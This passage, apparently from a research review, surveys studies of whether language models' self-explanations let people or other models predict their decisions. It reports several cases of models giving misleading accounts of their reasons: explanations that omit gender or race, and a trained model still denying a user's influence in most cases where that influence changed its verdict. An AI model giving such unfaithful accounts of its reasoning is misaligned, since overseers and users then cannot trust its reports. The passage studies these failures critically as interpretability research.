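Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors get the counterfactual wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the frontier models.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 appealed to a similar principle and made the same switch. Both models chose the option that killed the men in each case, and neither gave gender as a reason. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have wrongly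 predicted that the models would stay on course in the second case.

The name "highly misleading" is stronger than the definition. An explanation can meet the definition even if no predictor would have been right without it, so the 5% to 15% includes cases that were hard to predict anyway, and some in which the model's answer was close to random.

In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned more than $50,000, giving her occupation as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education. Its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, but because both were changed at once, this pair can't show which one made the difference.

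On the income questions, highly misleading explanations were about as common when race, sex or age changed as when they didn't, but at least 1.4 times as common when education changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the failures mostly reflect the difficulty of describing how the model uses relevant features, rather than an attempt to hide social bias. This reading is reasonable, but such a coarse comparison could easily miss effects of 3 or 4 points like those in the loan and hiring experiments.

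### Model size and reasoning effort

In the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose steadily with size. Gemma 3 improved sharply between 1 and 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus scored 27%, 34% and 28%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of capability. Hase and Potts also found that larger models were no more faithful before their special training.

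The trend with model size is much clearer in a different test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks a model to explain its prediction by editing the input so that the prediction changes, then checks whether the edit works. Each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-point rise in the success rate. Size may matter more in this test because finding an edit that works is harder than listing reasons.

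More reasoning before the answer made little difference to how much explanations helped predict a model's decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better at high effort than with reasoning off, and GPT-5.2 showed no trend. Explanations that followed longer reasoning traces were, if anything, very slightly less helpful (correlations between −0.02 and −0.06), though difficult questions may cause both long traces and poor predictions.

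The models' stated confidence was a better indicator of when explanations helped. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 12 points when stated confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low, although stated confidence did not indicate whether the model's answer was correct.

### Traces compared with user-facing explanations

The full traces of the Qwen 3 models are available, so Mayne and colleagues could give three of the predictors either the trace or the explanation that a user would see. Both helped the predictors, but the explanation had a higher NSG for every model in the family. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135. The researchers suggest that the length of the traces made the relevant parts harder to find, and that the models had to name the important features only in the explanation.

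This fits Du and colleagues' finding that language models are poor at picking out the steps of a trace that matter. It suggests that a short explanation can be more useful than the trace it was made from, even though it contains less. It doesn't show that the explanation is more faithful, since the trace may report the same factors among so many others that the predictor couldn't weigh them. The questions also suited short explanations, because each description had about ten features and 135 words are enough to cover most of them.

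Other experiments have produced conflicting results about whether step-by-step reasoning or post-hoc explanations are better for prediction. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages. The predictor had to give the model's exact answer to another question about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning improved the predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while post-hoc explanations improved it by only 3 to 4. Some of the gain from reasoning may be leakage. In one printed example, the reasoning includes a statement that the passage doesn't mention the office the second question asks about, which reveals the answer. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with yes/no questions, found almost no difference between the two kinds of explanation.

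### Whether models know something about themselves

To test whether any plausible explanation would help as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three largest models of each family (two for Gemini) and left out predictors related to the original model or to the one that supplied the replacement.

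| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1–3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9–2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5–5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6–2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8–3.6) |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped predictors more than one from another model, even when the other model was stronger. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon, but GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Sonnet's emphasized her low salary for someone of her age and education. In the counterfactual, the employee had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave.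 All five predictors got each model's new prediction right when given its own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the privileged access hypothesis as the claim that a model can, when suitably prompted, use internal information that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour.

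One reason for caution is that a model's own explanations have only a small advantage over another model's. An explanation from another model kept 88% to 95% of the NSG, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. The advantage in accuracy is roughly one point or less. Similarly, in Hong and Roth's experiment with Wikipedia passages, one model's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for its own answers and by an average of 18 points for other models' answers.

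The advantage may also come from a model's consistent tendencies across questions rather than from introspection. The other models in this experiment were explaining their own answers, which happened to match the reference model's. Suppose that Sonnet generally treats low pay as the main reason people quit. It will then mention pay when it explains one prediction and rely on pay when it makes the next. Its explanation will predict its decisions better than GPT-5.2's does, even without any access to the computation behind a particular answer. A fairer comparison would use a model that had studied many of Sonnet's decisions before explaining a new one. *Would this change your answer?* makes a comparison closer to this and finds no advantage for the model explaining itself.

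The reasoning models' advantage might come from their own traces, which the other models never saw. Mayne and colleagues point out that the Gemma models, which don't write traces, also had an advantage. However, it was the smallest of the five, and it fell to 0.8 points when they included the smaller Gemma models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept their advantage with reasoning switched off, which is better evidence against this account.

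In their blog post, Mayne and colleagues themselves suggest a simpler possibility, that models may learn facts about their own behaviour during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes a finding by Song and colleagues that models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) than at predicting other models'.

### Dependence on the predictor

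NSG depends on the predictor that reads the explanation as well as on the explanation itself. The two strongest predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were right 78% to 79% of the time without explanations and gained about 5 percentage points from them. The other three started at 65% to 68% and gained 11 to 12 points. Normalising reduces this gap, but the paper's figures still imply an NSG of about 23% with the two stronger predictors and 33% to 36% with the others. NSG could therefore shrink toward zero if better predictors need explanations less. The five predictors still ranked the 18 models similarly, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement.

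A predictor may also ignore a good explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of small text classifiers on test sets where half of the classifier's outputs were wrong. A predictor that classified every text correctly would have scored 0.5. Given only the task and the names of the classes, predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. Poché and colleagues suspect that predictors mostly solve the task themselves when it is easy.

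They also hid the class names to make the predictors rely on the explanations. But the explanations that scored best then merely revealed which hidden label meant "surgeon". Mayne and colleagues subtract the accuracy predictors reach without explanations, so prior knowledge doesn't inflate the gain. A low gain, however, may mean the predictor used the explanation poorly.

### Human readers

The evidence is less encouraging when people, the intended readers of explanations, make the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, recruited 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The study used 50 yes/no questions that GPT-4 had answered, each with seven follow-up questions. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 said no, and one follow-up was whether they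 could if altered to the right size, shape and weight. The volunteers guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, first without its explanation and then with it.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. With about 700 guesses in each round, the two-point gain could easily be chance, and practice may have helped because the explanations always came in the second round. Confidence rose much more than the gain in accuracy can justify. On follow-ups that changed a condition, like the one about the Oscars, people were right only 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, which is worse than random guessing.

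The volunteers' comments help explain this. Volunteers did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up. Some switched from a right answer to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One reasoned that since the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

The same kind of explanation seemed to help language models far more than people, with gains of about 30 points for GPT-3.5, the weaker judge, and about 15 for GPT-4.1, the stronger one. The comparison is uneven, though, because the models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people always had to choose. In one condition, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.66, mostly because it guessed on 77% of the questions instead of 44%. On the questions where it guessed, its accuracy rose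 only from 0.81 to 0.85. If a coin toss had replaced every refusal, its overall accuracy would have risen from 0.64 to 0.77, a gain of 14 points instead of 30.

That is still well above the human gain. On the questions that both answered, the judges' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Mayne and colleagues used no human predictors. Their explanations came from newer models and their questions were more uniform, so people might do better in their setup, but language models' gains are not good evidence of that.

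### Prediction without an account of the process

An explanation can predict a model's decisions and still give the wrong reason. In real medical records, for example, age and menopause tend to change together. If a model relied on menopause but cited age, someone predicting its decisions from that explanation would still often be right. Editing the records could separate the effects of age and menopause, but only by creating the impossible patients that Mayne and colleagues wanted to avoid.

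*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues more generally that a model writes an explanation in a separate computation from the one that produced its answer, and that this second computation may never use the information that determined the answer. We can't tell from behaviour whether it did, because when an explanation omits a known cause, the model may not have used that cause while writing, or may have used it without naming it. A high NSG therefore supports using explanations to predict a model's decisions, but is weak evidence of how the model reached them.

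The predictions also hold only for cases close to the original. For Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell as the counterfactuals differed in more features. On a set of written questions about social stereotypes, with counterfactuals generated by a language model, NSG was 9% for Qwen 3 32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment.

Most importantly, NSG requires an answer that a predictor can get exactly right, and Mayne and colleagues describe extending it to free text as an open problem. A test on free text has to score how many features of the text a reader can predict from an explanation, and how often those predictions are correct.

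## Explanations of free-text answers: news summaries and medical advice

Limpijankit and colleagues built such a test by adapting one that Chen and colleagues had used mainly for yes/no questions. In the original test, language models read an explanation and wrote up to ten related questions. Annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and they dropped the questions for which it implied neither yes nor no. Precision was the share of the remaining questions on which the model that gave the explanation also gave the implied answer.

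In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country and the sandwich contains bacon. This explanation implies that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. On questions of this kind, GPT-4's precision was 81% for explanations written before the answer and 84% for those written after it. Random answers would have scored about 50%.

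A reader can't predict the exact wording of free text, so Limpijankit and colleagues have the reader predict the set of all texts that contain what the explanation marks as important. An annotator doesn't need to list these texts, only to check whether the model's output has the expected content.

### Splitting an explanation into units

The test has five steps:

1. The model under test writes an output and an explanation.
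2. GPT-4 Turbo splits the explanation into units, which are short, separate points such as "key event and its timing".
3. GPT-4 Turbo also writes new inputs to which the explanation should apply.
4. The model under test responds to each new input.
5. An annotator, who may be a person or GPT-4 Turbo, looks for the units in the new input and the new output.

Let x′ be a new input and M(x′) the model's output for it. The three measures are then:

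- Simulatability: x′ is simulatable if every unit that the explanation relies on appears in x′. The researchers discard all other inputs.
- Precision = (expected units that appear in M(x′)) / (all expected units)
- Generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of simulatable inputs

Similarity here is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts. An explanation has high generality if it applies to a storm, an election and a football match, and low generality if it applies only to people with the same three symptoms.

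For news, the same list of units applies to both the input and the output. If the explanation mentions quotes, the new article must contain quotes, and the new summary should too. Medical advice needs two lists, because a symptom in the question doesn't reappear as a symptom in the advice. GPT-4 Turbo sorts the units into facts about the patient, which the new question must contain, and suggestions, which the new reply should contain.

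The paper's medical example starts with a patient who has had a runny nose and frequent sneezing for over three months. The explanation contains three suggestions: an examination by endoscopy or imaging, a bacterial culture, and a saline nasal wash. The new patient describes congestion, a constant runny nose and sneezing fits over the last few months. The runny nose, sneezing and duration all match the first patient's, so the case is simulatable. The model recommends an antihistamine, a saline nasal spray and a humidifier to the new patient. The annotator accepts the spray as a match for the saline wash but finds neither of the other suggestions, so the precision is 1/3. If the model had also recommended an endoscopy, the precision would have been 2/3.

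This scoring is more forgiving than the yes/no version, where a prediction is either right or wrong. Under the paper's initial definition, an output with two of three expected units falls outside the predicted set and should score 0. The difference is large when explanations have several units. If each of an explanation's four units independently appears in 81% of outputs, all four appear together in only 43%.

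Precision also does not account for anything the explanation leaves out. The antihistamine in the example does not lower precision, although a reader of the explanation would not have expected it. Similarly, omitting the friend's remark from an explanation of cover letter advice would not lower its precision.

### The human evaluation of GPT-4 Turbo

Limpijankit and colleagues used CNN and Daily Mail articles, and patients' questions from a Taiwanese health website, machine-translated from Mandarin. The human evaluation covers only GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The model wrote roughly 15 explanations of each type for each task, with three new inputs per explanation. Students without specialist knowledge looked for the units.

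| Task | Explanation written | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summary | before the answer | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summary | after the answer (post hoc) | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | before the answer | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | after the answer (post hoc) | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Post-hoc explanations scored 0.08 higher than explanations written before the answer on both tasks, but this difference was not statistically significant. The difference between the two tasks was statistically significant.

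The sample is too small to show that the order of explanation and answer makes no difference. Each type of explanation had about 26 usable medical cases. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 0.24 in favour of post-hoc explanations to 0.08 in favour of explaining first. The true interval is probably wider, because several cases share the same explanation. The data make a large advantage for explaining first unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

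The explanations written first are also only a few sentences long and follow a format that the prompt prescribes, unlike the reasoning traces that current models produce. Limpijankit and colleagues leave reasoning models to future work. Their result concerns the order of two short texts, so it provides little evidence about an explanation drawn from thousands of words of reasoning.

Another reason the order might not matter is that GPT-4 Turbo, when it explains first, writes a new explanation for each patient and bases its advice on that one. The first explanation could have fully determined the first patient's advice and still be a poor guide to the next patient's. Precision measures whether the model's reasons stay the same from case to case, not whether they were the real reasons in the first case.

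### Errors in splitting and matching

The medical scores depend on how GPT-4 Turbo split the explanations, and it often made mistakes. The annotators judged that it had split 96% of the news explanations correctly, but only 57% of the medical ones (17 of 30). Its most common mistake was missing a detail. In one explanation, it left "anxiety and stress" out of the facts about the patient but kept cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety among the suggestions. A new patient with the same chest and stomach symptoms but no anxiety would then count as a valid case, and the model would lose points for not recommending the therapy. In another explanation, it listed possible heat-induced asthma as a symptom rather than a potential diagnosis. Few patients would mention that in a question, so valid cases could be excluded.

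Medical cases were also harder to construct. Only 52 of the 90 new patient questions contained every required fact, compared with 74 of 76 news articles (the paper's breakdown of the articles adds up to 78). One of the sample questions in the prompt for this step would have failed the same test, because it mentions a dripping nose but no sneezing. The yes/no experiment also discarded many cases, as only about 59% of its questions were simulatable, almost the same share as for the medical questions.

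Annotators agreed reasonably well. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.54 between pairs of annotators for news (with one pair at only 0.35) and 0.74 for medical advice, compared with about 0.50 for the yes/no questions. It may be easier to look for one small unit at a time than to decide what a whole explanation implies. Agreement was probably lower on news because the units were more abstract, since it is easier to agree on whether a reply mentions a bacterial culture than on whether a summary contains "surprising or contradictory details".

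To check the procedure, Limpijankit and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the original explanation while it responded to the new inputs. Precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the medical scores were low because the model didn't follow its explanation, not because of the test. The check does show that an output can score 1.00, but a model with a list of suggestions in its prompt can copy them whether or not they suit the new patient. By copying them, it would have recommended therapy to the patient without anxiety and still scored 1.00, so this check can't detect the splitting errors.

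### Three more models

GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people averaged 0.61 for news and 0.65 for medical advice. This was close enough to the agreement between people that the researchers used it as the annotator in a larger experiment. They collected 50 explanations of each type from each of three models and wrote five new inputs per explanation. The table shows precision.

| Model | News, explained first | News, post hoc | Medical, explained first | Medical, post hoc |
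|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The gap between news summaries and medical advice appeared again for every model. Generality was also much higher for news (0.59 to 0.67) than for medical advice (0.19 to 0.21). Of the 250 cases in each condition, 153 to 193 were usable for news but only 55 to 122 for medical advice.

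Whether a model explains before or after answering seems to matter here, with opposite effects on the two tasks. Explaining first raised precision by 6 to 9 points for news and lowered it by 10 to 19 points for medical advice. All three models showed this pattern, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The news result, however, contradicts the human evaluation, in which post-hoc explanations scored higher.

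Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that explaining first suits summarisation because the explanation lays out an approach before the model applies it. On medical advice, post-hoc explanations may score higher because they repeat the reply more closely, without being any more faithful. The explain-first prompt calls for an explanation with several next steps and then a concise suggestion, so the explanation can list steps that the short reply leaves out. A model that explains afterwards already has its reply and can limit the explanation to what the reply recommended.

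Counting how many of an explanation's suggestions appear in the original reply would test this. If only two thirds did, the explanation's precision would be unlikely to be much above 0.67 even for a second patient with an identical question. Asking the original question again would show how much the advice varies when nothing about the patient has changed. Without these two figures, it is hard to tell how bad a score of 0.5 is.

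### Skill-based and knowledge-based tasks

Limpijankit and colleagues interpret the gap between news and medicine as a difference between skill-based and knowledge-based tasks. Summarizing requires selecting the main elements of a text, a skill that works in much the same way for any article. Medical advice draws on facts stored in the model, and a small change in the question can make different facts relevant. In their example, the model might tell a person with chest pain during exercise to train less intensely. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it.

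This plausibly explains why medical advice is harder to predict, but it also suggests that some of the low scores aren't failures of explanation. A doctor who honestly explained the first piece of advice would give different advice to the person with the supplement, and would also score badly. The test assumes that the listed facts lead to the same suggestions whatever else the new question contains, but medical explanations rarely imply this. Saying that persistent sneezing may call for an endoscopy limits a model's later answers much less than the general claim in the yes/no experiment that all aquatic animals swim, which implies an answer about starfish.

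The prompts for the two tasks also differed in ways unrelated to skill or knowledge. The news prompt told the models to explain themselves only in abstract terms, without revealing the topic, and warned of heavy penalties for explanations that were too specific. The medical prompt asked for the patient's particular situation and concrete next steps. Much of the difference in generality therefore came from the prompts. The researchers chose these formats deliberately to reflect what they saw as the nature of each task, but this makes it impossible to separate the effects of task and format.

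Asking for abstract explanations of medical advice and specific explanations of summaries could show whether the scores depend on the explanation's format or on the task. An abstract explanation of medical advice might be "name the most likely cause, recommend a test for it and add something the patient can do at home". This would apply to thousands of patients, and most replies would probably conform to it. A specific explanation of a summary, such as "the article is about a transplant chain, so the summary gives the number of recipients", would apply to very few articles. If the scores depended on the format, the distinction between skill and knowledge would explain little.

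Cover letters would be a useful third task because they don't fit neatly into either category. The advice to cut a generic opening applies to any letter that has one, while the advice to start with the exhibition depends on one applicant's history. Chen and colleagues found that explanations aren't always more precise on easier tasks. Their models' explanations were more precise when the task was to choose the better of two replies to a post (89%) than when it was to answer yes/no questions (80%), although the models were less accurate at choosing replies. The researchers suspected that the complexity of the model's decision process mattered more than the task's difficulty.

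### Vague explanations

The high scores for news are also problematic because the explanations come close to describing news writing in general. They consist of units such as the key event, surprising details, quotes and related earlier events, and almost any competent summary will include the key event. The scoring can also be generous. In a sample that the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo as a guide, the unit "aggregated statistics" counts as present in a summary because the summary contains the word "six", the number of kidney patients who received transplants.

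This problem is worse because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new articles after reading the explanation, with instructions to produce articles whose summary it could confidently guess. An article written around four elements will probably make them prominent, so any model's summary would tend to include them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues note in their blog post that both this study and the yes/no one rely on counterfactuals written by language models, while their own work uses existing records, a difference they consider important.

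Generality doesn't penalise vague explanations either. An explanation that fits every article has the most varied set of simulatable inputs, so it scores well on generality. Its units are also easy to find, so it scores well on precision too. Limpijankit and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that many generated articles had the same structure but got high generality scores because their topics differed.

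Still, the summaries don't always contain the expected units. Llama's precision for news was as low as 0.66, so its summaries lacked about a third of them. In the paper's example, the summary of an article about renewable energy subsidies contains no quotes. The annotation also marks "related or prior events" as missing, although the summary refers to an announcement three months earlier, so this unit was hard to judge even in an example chosen for the paper.

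The scores are not compared with those of an explanation that contains no information about the particular model. One could score a generic explanation, such as "report what happened, who was involved and why it matters", against every model's summaries, or swap explanations between models. If the generic version scored 0.8, one could learn nothing about GPT-4 Turbo from its 0.81. The medical scores need a comparison with predictions made from the reply alone, because the suggestions in an explanation largely repeat those in the reply. A reader who had seen only the reply to the first patient might predict the reply to the second just as well. Normalized Simulatability Gain includes this comparison.

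In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had 12 models predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models could see the exact test items, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their measured behaviour. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of 0.28, so the first result need not reflect self-knowledge. The models predicted rates rather than explaining answers, but a model's precise explanation of its news summary could likewise describe how language models in general summarise rather than how it wrote that summary.

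Chen and colleagues did check for bad explanations by making the models explain answers they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. They also proposed a method for free text that would expose vague explanations. A predictor would see the model's real output mixed with fake ones and use the explanation to pick out the real one. If the explanation fits all of them, the predictor can only guess, with a known expected score (25% with three fakes). Choosing the fakes is difficult. If the explanation is that names are important in a summary, fakes without names make the task easy, perhaps too easy. Other models' summaries of the same article would be a harder test, because the predictor would need an explanation of what is distinctive about this model's summary.

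### Work on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the unit-by-unit test on reasoning models or on the leading models of 2026. Hong and Roth's experiments used questions with short answers, and they note that their results may not extend to cases such as open-ended generation and summarisation.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses prediction as a training objective, scoring an explanation by how well it helps an outside predictor anticipate the model's sampled behaviour. Its example of an easy-to-use explanation is that the model refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This rule is crude, but unlike the news explanations it also states when the behaviour will not occur, so a single refusal of a prompt without the word would prove it wrong. A summary explanation in this form would have to state what the model leaves out, which the unit test never checks. For example,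 it might state that the model includes quotes only from people directly involved.

*Would this change your answer?* contains the closest recent application to ordinary requests, and it found that untrained models' explanations gave predictors no measurable help. The predictors judged yes/no claims about the model's behaviour instead of looking for units, so their accuracy can be compared with and without the explanation, even though the model's replies are free text.

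## Explanations tested on real user conversations

Real conversations contain no planted hints, and nobody knows in advance what influenced the model's reply. *Would this change your answer?*, by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that runs experiments to find these influences. CHIVE takes 91% of its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. The rest come from datasets that add system prompts and tools.

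Deleting a random sentence from a request usually has no interesting effect, so CHIVE has to find both a surprising behaviour and an edit that accounts for it.

### From an odd reply to a tested cause

In one conversation, the user wants an explanation of a 50-line animation script. The script contains a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a whole number from 0 up to but not including max, then adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma 3 27B usually says 2 to 9. CHIVE handles such a case in four steps:

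1. Sample: the model under test, called the target, answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Screen: Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected their behaviour is. If the behaviour is odd enough and occurs in at least 30% of them, Opus writes a yes/no question that defines it. Here, the question is whether the response treats max as the top of the range.
3. Investigate: an Opus agent edits the prompt to test possible causes. After each edit, the target answers 30 more times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the same yes/no question to every response.
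4. Verify: a judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Investigations need an average of at least 8 over five scorings to enter the test data.

Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters a and b. The table also shows the other edits.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
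| None | 87% |
| max and min become a and b | 3% |
| max and min become range and offset | 20% |
| max and min become upper and lower | 57% |
| Only max gets a new name | 17% |
| The function appears without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment explains what the parameters do | 73% |
| The user asks for bugs in the function | 43% |

The agent concluded that Gemma relies on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic, even though Gemma often does the arithmetic correctly in the same reply. The experiments support this well, since the mistake becomes more common as the names sound more like limits.

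The agent's report also labels some causes as refuted, including the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, so that experiment doesn't refute the idea, even if the names matter more. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they base their tests only on the measured effects of the edits.

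### Claims, filters and costs

Each investigation yields up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Renaming the parameters a and b shifted the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. Removing the rest of the script shifted it by about 6 points, so a claim about that edit would be false.

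Edits with effects between 15 and 50 points produce no claims, because with only 30 responses per version, random variation would mislabel many claims near the 30-point line. The false claims are not easy to spot, because the agent had picked each of those edits as worth testing. The model that describes an edit isn't given the edit's result, so its wording can't reveal whether the claim is true.

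The researchers then dropped claims with a vague mechanism, such as a loose association between several story elements and a character's name. They also dropped claims whose effect didn't recur when another agent redid the edit from its description, and edits that changed more than one thing, a problem that complicated the experiments on loan applications. For Gemma, filtering and balancing left 1,294 of 4,433 claims. The main findings were the same on the unfiltered claims.

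An investigation costs $1 to $2 in Opus fees, excluding the cost of running the target. A version for training data uses fewer experiments and 10 responses per prompt instead of 30. It costs about $0.90, and the researchers ran it 28,330 times for about $26,000. An open model, Qwen3.5-397B, could investigate for less than a tenth of the price of Opus. A weaker investigator may find less interesting behaviours, but it doesn't make the true or false labels wrong, because they depend on the measured shifts.

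### Explanations read from a model's activations

Researchers can use these claims to test any source of explanations by checking whether it helps a predictor. They first tested tools that turn a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into words. Such tools might reveal a reason that the model's own text leaves out. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes the activation at a single token in words. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into many features, each with a short label.

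The predictor read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also query one of the tools up to five times. The table shows the AUC on the claims about Gemma (0.5 is chance).

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
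| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help with a second target, Qwen3-8B, either. More tool calls and better prompts made no difference.

The tools' output usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge found an explicit statement that the edited part caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the conversation.

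Some of the autoencoder's descriptions were misleading. When a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its prompt. The descriptions were about famous streamers, which made xqc's fame a plausible but incorrect explanation for the choice. After reading them, the predictor lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

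Activations contain information about what a model is about to write. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a test with multiple-choice questions about a reply the model has not yet written, such as how it will begin. An activation oracle trained on similar questions got 71% right, compared with 48% for an outside model that read only the prompt. But predicting the reply accurately doesn't show which part of the prompt caused it.

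The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, where the tool could reveal a concept that wasn't in the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, the cause is usually already in the prompt, along with many other possible causes. In their blog post, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, including those in Anthropic's safety reports. All four researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

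### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

Without special training, even strong models can wrongly predict what would change their answers. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem. GPT-5.5 then changed its answer from 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10. When asked whether the edit would change their answer, both models answered no.

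Karvonen and colleagues used their investigations to train two models on such questions. Each example gives the model one of its own conversations and a claim about an edit, and the model answers yes or no. Opus investigated the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, while Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so any improvement in the larger model couldn't come from copying a stronger investigator.

Both models improved substantially on claims from new WildChat conversations, and also improved on conversations from PETRI, a tool in which one model tests another in simulated and often risky situations. After training, their AUC on every set was within 0.03 of that of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without special training. On the unfiltered claims they did slightly better than Opus, mostly where the mechanism was vague. General knowledge of a model's habits may help more in those cases than close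 reading.

Training on varied conversations also transferred to hints, which it didn't target, whereas Hase and Potts had found almost no benefit when they moved beyond hints. One test used posts about personal conflicts in which the user gave an opinion on who was at fault. The other used multiple-choice questions from MMLU with a planted hint. Each model saw its own answer, which agreed with the hint, and had to say whether removing the hint would change it. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, first for cases where removing the hint did change the answer and then for cases where it did not.

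| Who answers | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Cue mattered | Cue didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82 | 9 | 83 | 53 |
| Opus on Qwen3-8B | 67 | 12 | 75 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11 | 0 | 45 | 1 |
| Opus on Qwen3.5-397B | 32 | 3 | 62 | 3 |

The smaller model went from always saying yes to distinguishing the cases well for opinions, but much less well for cues. The larger model's improvement would be less useful in practice, because after training it still denied the user's influence in 89% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its verdict. The probabilities behind its answers separated the cases better than the answers did, so a lower threshold for "yes" would help, but someone who simply asks the model sees only the answer.

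The MMLU results may also reflect the predictor's knowledge of the subject. The cue pointed to a random option, which was sometimes correct, so answers that didn't depend on the cue were more likely to be correct. A predictor could therefore do fairly well by checking whether the answer was correct. The researchers think this probably helped Opus.

### Training a model to write the explanation

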